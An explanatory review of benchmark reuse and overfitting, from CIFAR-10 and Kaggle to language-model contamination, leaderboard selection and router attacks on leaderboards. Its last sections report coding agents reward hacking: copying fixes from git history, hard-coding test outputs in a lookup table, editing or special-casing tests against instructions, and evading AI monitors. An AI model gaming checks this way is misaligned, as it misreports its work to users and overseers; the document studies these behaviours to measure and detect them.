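Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy on the new images. If it had caused the drop, later models should have suffered most, since their designers had seen the most test results. But each point gained on the original test set was accompanied by a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet images.

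The slope of 1.69 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images will spread out classifiers whose scores were bunched near 100%, whether or not anyone has overfitted. A fairer comparison converts each accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier in this model drops by the same number of standard deviations.

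That is almost exactly what happened on CIFAR-10, and it supports their conclusion better than the slope does. On ImageNet, the best model lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet, an older model. If adaptive overfitting caused the whole difference, it would account for about 1.5 of the 10.7 points the best model lost.

The more likely cause of the drop is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. On average, 73% of workers had picked each image as an example of its class in the first set, 85% in the second and 93% in the third. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three sets contained correctly labelled images, so a detail of how people chose them changed the scores by about 14 points.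 That is as large as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst post-AlexNet neural networks in the study.

These comparisons cannot detect adaptive overfitting that inflates every model's score equally. Recht and colleagues point out that finding it would probably require new images from exactly the same source, chosen in exactly the same way.

### Competitions with a second, hidden score

Kaggle competitions come close to meeting that requirement. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, and their private scores determine the winner at the end. The two parts are equally hard on average, so if public scores are consistently higher than private ones, adaptive overfitting is the natural explanation.

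*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, most of the average differences lay between −2 and +2 points, spread about evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and the other four had very little data, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from seven people.

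A speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions, far more than a majority-vote attack would need to overfit its 3,171 public test examples. Yet the top tenth of submissions did about one point better on the private test set than on the public one. In an insurance competition with slightly more submissions, the top tenth did about one point worse on the private set. A more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Some adaptive overfitting therefore probably occurred, but it was small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

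### Why ordinary research did so little damage

One reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

If two models succeed on the same images, an easy test set raises both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. With 50,000 test images, the difference between two scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points if the models agree on 85% of images, and 0.28 points if they agree on 62%. Similarity between models also gives a researcher who tests a thousand of them fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. By a standard calculation, 257,397 models, fixed in advance,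 can be tested on ImageNet before the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than a percentage point exceeds 5%. Mania and colleagues show that similarity raises that number at least fourfold.

Their figures assume models fixed in advance, so they do not rule out an adaptive attack. Their theorem for adaptive choice requires that all the models a researcher might have tried fall into a limited number of groups of similar models, which is hard to check.

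Another possible reason is that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent developed a model while repeatedly checking its score on a validation set, which is data held out for comparing candidates. Another agent summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third had to reproduce the result using only the summary and the training data.

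The agent largely succeeded across eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A 32-token summary has no room for the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so most of the improvement must have been real. But the mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 percentage points, because it counts every possible 32-token string as a method the agent might have chosen.

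Bertran and colleagues also tried a version of the Ladder in which the agent saw only whether each model beat the previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. If seven of 50 submissions are improvements, including the first, which counts automatically, there are about 14 million possible feedback histories. With 5,000 validation examples, this limit on the number of histories guarantees that the final score is within 4.7 points of its true value.

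The results changed when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on a separate held-out set. The short summaries did not reproduce these false gains. Benchmarks therefore seem to last partly because people search with restraint, and partly because of the properties of the test sets.

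### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of openly breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a researcher chooses before training. The team ran 30 searches for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks. Each search trained 30 models with random combinations of settings, making 36,000 models in total. From each search they picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, then compared the two models' test scores.

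| Benchmark | Task | Average gain from tuning on the test set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying photographs | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MNIST-1D | Classifying simple artificial signals | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| RTE | Judging whether one text implies another | 1.26 to 2.81 |

The ranges cover the eight designs. The gains on RTE are probably larger partly because it has only 2,767 total examples, compared with 60,000 for CIFAR-10. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

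The same design came first on every benchmark, whichever set the researchers used for tuning. Lower down, only two neighbouring pairs changed places. This stability depends on tuning every design on the same set. When the researchers tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival that had ranked above them.

Random search is a weak optimiser, however. Keeping the best of 30 candidates corresponds to only about 2.4 nats, and the search chooses each combination of settings without using earlier results. The experiment therefore tests the mild kind of inflation, which grows like √(log k / n), not the adaptive kind. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

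In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a search that learns from earlier results. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program, and the researchers used the same 2,000 or 10,000 test examples throughout to decide which changes to keep. Under existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

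Their own rule, REUSE, reduced this to 0%. Like the Ladder, it limits feedback, since the language model is told only which change was accepted, if any. It also requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, to account for every possible history of decisions. By round 200, a search that has accepted five changes could have followed any of about 81 trillion histories.

This makes the rule very cautious. Suppose each change affects the outcome on 5% of 10,000 test examples, and the researchers allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a false improvement. The rule can reliably detect a true gain of about 0.8 points in the first round, but by round 200, after five accepted changes, the gain has to be about 2.3 points to be reliably detected. Even so, REUSE finished within 0.04 points of the most accurate of the other methods. The small difference suggests that false improvements did little lasting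 harm in this setting, where most accepted changes were real.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rank models mainly by a single accuracy figure. Benchmarks for language models often report results on many tasks, which users weight differently depending on the tasks they care about. Each weighting produces its own ranking and leader. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that having many rankings weakens the protection that comes from giving feedback only when a submission sets a new record, because many more submissions can set one.

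Suppose three models arrive in turn, with the following error rates on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | A weighting that makes it the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | Any, as the first to arrive |
| B | 40% | 40% | Equal weights: 40%, against 50% for A |
| C | 90% | 10% | Task 2 only: 10%, against 40% for B |

B and C each beat every earlier model by at least 10 points under some weighting of the tasks. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each one beats all earlier ones by a given margin under some weighting. With one task and a 10-point margin it is 11, because the error rate can fall from 100% to 0% in ten steps. If users can weight the tasks in any proportions, frontier capacity can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

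The leaderboard has to publish each new leader's score, which contains information about the test set. An attacker can therefore make a long series of submissions, each of which becomes the leader under some weighting, and use their scores to learn about the hidden answers. Allouah and Duchi prove that such an attack works even if the leaderboard names only an approximate leader and gives no scores.

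Their main theorem describes how large a test set must be to keep the leading scores accurate, even with the best possible rule for reporting them. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, it grows like √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Even the √k rate requires the leaderboard to add carefully chosen noise to its scores. If it reports plain averages, the test set must grow in proportion to k to withstand the majority-vote attack.

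The theorem describes the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks, using stored results. They created thousands of routers that randomly assigned each question to one of two existing language models. They then used the leaderboard's feedback to select routers, and combined those by majority vote into a final router.

In one version of the attack, the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score. In the other, it showed a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. The table shows the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner, meaning a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

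| Benchmark | Overall records only | Results by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The average of 48.5% also shows that reporting only overall records is not enough to stop a determined attacker. When Allouah and Duchi set the Ladder's margin to require an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with results by task. Larger margins reduced the share further but also hid some real improvements.

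The attack used up to 32,768 submissions designed to extract information, whereas researchers developed image classifiers very differently. It did not involve leaked test questions or the other ways of gaming a public leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters the same weakness. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided the design of later models and then checking the resulting gains on fresh questions.

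## Language-model benchmarks and public leaderboards

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gave useful rankings for about a decade, partly because researchers reused them with some restraint. Language-model benchmarks face heavier pressure to optimise, because developers advertise new models by their benchmark scores and can test many versions before publishing one result. Developers also train models on text from the web, which contains many benchmarks' questions and answers.

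Three kinds of optimisation can raise a score by more than the model has improved:

- Selection: the developer tests several variants and publishes only the best result.
- Targeting: the developer trains the model on material that resembles the benchmark, without using the test questions themselves.
- Contamination: the test questions or answers are in the training data, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose.

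### Publishing the best of several variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 15 points higher than another should win about 52% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the operators let some companies test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants while preparing to release Llama 4, Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

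Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the highest-scoring variant will appear, on average, about 15 points better than it is. With 27 variants, it will appear about 20 points better.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is less likely to be due to chance.

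When the variants differ, part of the winner's lead is real, as in the job interview. If the true scores of ten variants also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 22 points above the average variant. Half of that lead will come from choosing a better variant, which is ordinary product development, and the other half will be inflation. It is unclear from the paper's simulations how large the total gain is in practice. In one place Singh and colleagues report about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

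The leaderboard's operators replied that they invited every provider to submit more models, and that a company that chose to test more was not treating its rivals unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but it would not remove the bias, because every published score would then be the best of several. Counting only the votes cast after a model's release would remove it. If the operators instead pool all the votes, and the winning variant collects three times as many after its release as before, the 15 points of inflation shrink to about 4.

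### Training towards a benchmark

The Arena's prompts are also useful as training data. A company that runs its own model for the site can record every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

To test how much Arena data helps, they fine-tuned a model several times with the same training budget but different shares of that data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The higher score probably reflects a real improvement on the kind of request that Arena users make, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of general ability.

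One way to detect targeting is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote over a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on measures such as how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped very little.

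MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, October 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. It starts from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks. As the research group Epoch AI explains, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects concerned, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks and updated the tests to match. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

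The research group GAIR repeated the comparison in November 2026 for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of those at the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These drops are consistent with targeting, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Zhang and colleagues could compare how often people solved the old and new problems, but GAIR had no such check. A model built before DeepSWE existed would be a useful control, because any drop in its score would have to come from the difficulty of the changed tasks.

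LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that, on LatchBio's test tasks, Kimi K3 (the predecessor of K3.1 Pro) referred to being evaluated far more often than Claude and GPT models did. Heavy training on graded tasks would explain the difference, but the difference alone does not show that K3's scores are inflated.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is hard to prove from scores alone, because a high score may just mean that a model is good. Some earlier tests gave a model the first half of a benchmark question and checked whether it could supply the rest, but a model can sometimes predict the ending without having seen the question before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a stricter test for base models, which have learned to predict huge amounts of text but have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot or an agent.

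The researchers gave the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models normally continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers counted another item from the same test set as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, including the question, any options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

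HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. After solving one, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with the reference solutions. It even reproduced the original's typo "examble", so the match can't plausibly be a coincidence.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. They then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives the share of items leaked on three benchmarks and the average scores on all 20, in per cent.

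| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, and MiMo from second to third. But the new ranking marks every leaked item wrong, which assumes the model could not have solved any of them without seeing them first. Under this rule, ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, though it solved all six problems that were not leaked.

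The published figures also let us calculate each model's score on the remaining items. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives the clearest sign that leaks helped ERNIE. ERNIE answered 76% of its leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the others, about the same as the other three models' overall scores of 48% to 51%. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, ERNIE got 97% of the other questions right, so the leaks seem to have mattered much less. ERNIE would average about 84% on the remaining items across all 20 benchmarks and still come first.

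That average is probably too high, because the test can't detect items that a model has seen but doesn't recite. A model that recites 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems has very likely seen the other six. ERNIE's true average is probably between 69% and 84%, a range that includes both first and last place.

A few matches are also false alarms. WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models had matches on 13% to 14% of its items. The researchers warn against treating these matches as evidence of leakage but still mark the items wrong, which accounts for about a third of the small drops in score for Hy3 and DeepSeek.

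The results don't show that anyone deliberately trained on HumanEval. The benchmark has been public since 2021, so copies could have entered the training data with ordinary web pages, although long recitations in the original order suggest that the data included a copy of the dataset itself. The researchers did not run the same test on older base models, so the results also don't show whether base models are becoming more contaminated, as the paper's title implies.

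### Recalling hidden grading rules

The evidence of a recent change is stronger for coding agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent a task to complete on a computer and checks the result with tests that the agent can't see. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, looked for cases where an agent stated a rule that was only in those tests. K3.1 Pro did this in 23.3% of its attempts, and its predecessor K3 never did. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule.

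GAIR repeated the search in two ways for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. In one, the agents did the tasks. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions. Another AI model then judged whether the output contained any hidden rules.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

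One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no limits given on how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This example is weaker than it looks, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices and a model trained on them could guess the ranges.

But guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the newer model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. So K3 should have had much the same general knowledge to guess from. Most likely, K3.1 Pro was exposed to the tests, or something derived from them, during that later training. Recalling a rule from training is different from exploiting a checker during the task, which agents can do without earlier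 exposure to it.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding ability. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a real bug or missing feature and the project's code from before programmers addressed it. The model solves the problem if its changes pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those with obvious faults.

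In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems:

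- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for features the description never mentioned.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, although the news site The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. If those 82 problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already close to that.

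The faulty tests also give contaminated models a larger advantage. One test requires a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem independently will probably choose another name and fail, while one that has memorised the original fix will pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden test required, along with the software version that introduced it.

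OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some original fixes or the exact wording of some problem descriptions. GPT-5 could see the answers, so for the strongest cases OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The published examples show contamination in all three models but not how much it raised their scores.

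The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. Even so, OpenAI's evidence includes its own models, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, finds that errors in the tests alone are enough to make the top of the SWE-bench Verified ranking unreliable, because neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the size of those errors. Hu blames much of the difficulty in separating strong models on the pass-or-fail grading that most agent benchmarks use. When Hu re-ran some models on Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests measured and then discarded. Partial credit could therefore reveal differences between models without new tasks.

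### What published scores leave out

A benchmark can also mislead even when its questions are new and its tests are sound, because real jobs require things it doesn't measure. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, the AI company that builds the coding agent Devin, reports from the company's own experience that models struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes, so people still have to step in.

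A test with a complete description and a short, checkable answer may never penalise these weaknesses, so two models can get the same score and still differ in how useful they are to a programmer, even if neither developer has gamed the test.

Differences in set-up make published scores even harder to compare. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that developers often publish coding scores with very little detail about the prompts, tools or number of attempts. Taken at face value, the scores from one week in September 2026 put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a ranking that Marie doubts.

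### New, private and altered questions

New questions are the most direct remedy for contamination, but a new version of a benchmark usually changes more than the questions. Cognition updated its coding benchmark in October 2026 and published the same models' scores on the old and new versions, in per cent:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
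| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

These figures can't establish that SWE-2's developer trained it towards the old version, because the new version is also harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and its grading is stricter. Models that were only slightly behind on easy tasks may fall far behind on hard ones. The new version is probably better at separating current models, but measuring how inflated the old scores were requires questions of matched difficulty, like those in GSM1k.

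Private questions stay useful for longer because developers can't find them on the web. The startup Specific Labs bases its benchmark, Real-SWE, on code that it licenses from companies. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and software, the best of which succeeded 38.8% of the time. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could give that score a standard error of up to 15 points. Repeating the same tasks does not reduce this error.

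Keeping a benchmark private also makes its faults harder to find. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can't easily examine an evaluation whose methods and data are secret. Because SWE-bench Verified was public, OpenAI's reviewers could show exactly why certain tests were unfair. Sayed and Schuldt (2025) argue in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that closed leaderboards may also make it harder for smaller labs to gain recognition. Scale Labs therefore uses both private datasets, to prevent overfitting, and public ones, to allow comparison.

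Private questions do not stay completely private either, because the benchmark's owner has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. The developer can then collect them, as companies can with the Arena's prompts, unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it. The hidden answers and tests are easier to protect because the owner can do the grading.

Altering familiar tasks, as MaxxBench does, takes less work than writing new ones and allows a direct comparison with the originals. It works best as an occasional check, since developers can train on the altered versions once they are public. It also doesn't repair a faulty test unless the people making the changes look for faults. *SWE-Bench ProMax* made such repairs by rewriting every task description and reviewing the tests by hand to remove narrow and wide ones. But its 170 tasks come from real changes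 to software projects, so a model may still have seen the solutions where those projects are public.

None of these remedies prevents selection, because even with perfect questions a developer can test ten variants and publish only the luckiest score. Singh and colleagues want the Arena's operators to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, say, three private variants at a time. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of three equally good variants will score about 8 points too high on average, compared with 15 for the best of ten. But unless the operators also publish the discarded scores, a company could test three more variants the next month.

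## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent can get an undeserved score on a benchmark even if it saw none of the answers in training. It can read files, run commands and try again after each failure, so it can search during the task for a way to pass without doing the work. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in ways that don't serve the true objective. Here the proxy is usually a set of automated tests, and the true objective is a program that does what the user asked for.

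### How training on test results rewards shortcuts

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning on test results. The agent gets a task and a copy of the code, edits it, and receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each reward with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, one with a real fix and one by copying the answer from a forgotten file. The average reward is 0.25, so both passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. Training makes the choices in both passing attempts more likely, because both earned the same reward. If the model can't solve the task honestly, the copied answer is the only success it can learn from.

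Tests check very few of the cases a program must handle, though they avoid the errors a learned reward model can make when scoring unfamiliar answers. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers must work for 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. A hundred tests check only a hundred of those pairs, so a program that stores the hundred answers gets the same perfect score as one that adds the numbers.

Both kinds of shortcut occur in practice. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, during training, agents found official fixes in a project's git history, the record of past changes to its code, or copied finished code from a leftover build folder. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that added a file to the test folder while acknowledging a rule against changing the tests.

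Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company became suspicious when one of its models suddenly reached first place on a leaderboard without improving on other benchmarks. The agent had been mining git history. Removing the history was easy, but Poolside then found more hacks, and fixing the benchmark could not prevent some of them.

### Programs that work one feature at a time

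*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to write a complete program, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent sees a written specification and tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests combine the features in ways the specification requires. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, measures the overstatement.

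Over about 2,000 runs, most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps between the two of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under three search strategies. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or 27 by another figure in the same paper. This slope therefore describes bad runs rather than typical ones, and the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for code under 10,000 lines and 100 points for code over 25,000 lines.

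The most blatant hack came from OpenAI's Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a short code computed from each input. Its own compiler looked up the input in this table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

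Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept whichever version had the highest visible score, so it discarded this compiler. The search overoptimised in a single step, and with a smaller budget it would have ended with the better program.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking. That is a loose use of the term, because an honest programmer who overlooks how two features interact will also produce a gap. The gap is better evidence of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality than of the cause.

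Human supervision did not remove the gap between visible and held-out test results. Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human guidance, and it passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite never checks for. The 83.3% overstates how well the compiler did on unfamiliar tests, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from that same suite. If it passed all of those, it passed only about 66% of the rest.

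In an earlier study, the same team asked three models to improve existing code in runs of 100 rounds of changes each. The table gives the share of runs in which the visible score improved but the held-out score did not.

| Model | GPU programs (43 tasks) | Algorithms (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The differences in the last column are uncertain because there were only ten algorithm tasks. The GPU figures also include some honest work, since a component can become faster without speeding up the whole training run, which is what the held-out score measured. The trend is more informative. The share of GPU tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 points after 100.

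### Telling cheating from honest failure

*ImpossibleBench* removes the ambiguity by using tasks that no model can pass honestly. It takes problems from two coding benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the descriptions. If a description implies that a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

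On altered SWE-bench tasks, which involve real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The two sets differed in tools as well as tasks, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the output based on the count. Others returned an object that compared as equal to whatever the test checked it against.

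Agents cheat less often on tasks that have an honest solution, as most real tasks do. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming problems with tests they could read and edit. Nine problems were ambiguous, and their tests rejected some valid answers. One called for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the checker accepted only (20250126, 1).

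| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored test answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests, 145 clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used an incomplete rule of thumb, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored test answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Gabor and colleagues also withheld up to ten tests per problem to see whether these would expose cheating. On the clear problems, they flagged solutions that passed every visible test but failed a withheld one. These included two hacks and three solutions that relied on rules of thumb, but also four honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The check missed two other hacks by Claude Code because those failed even the visible tests.

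An AI judge that read the code did better. But people mainly reviewed solutions that an automated method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so they could easily have missed a hack that fooled every method. On ImpossibleBench, where a solution can pass only by cheating, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks.

### A user who only watches the score

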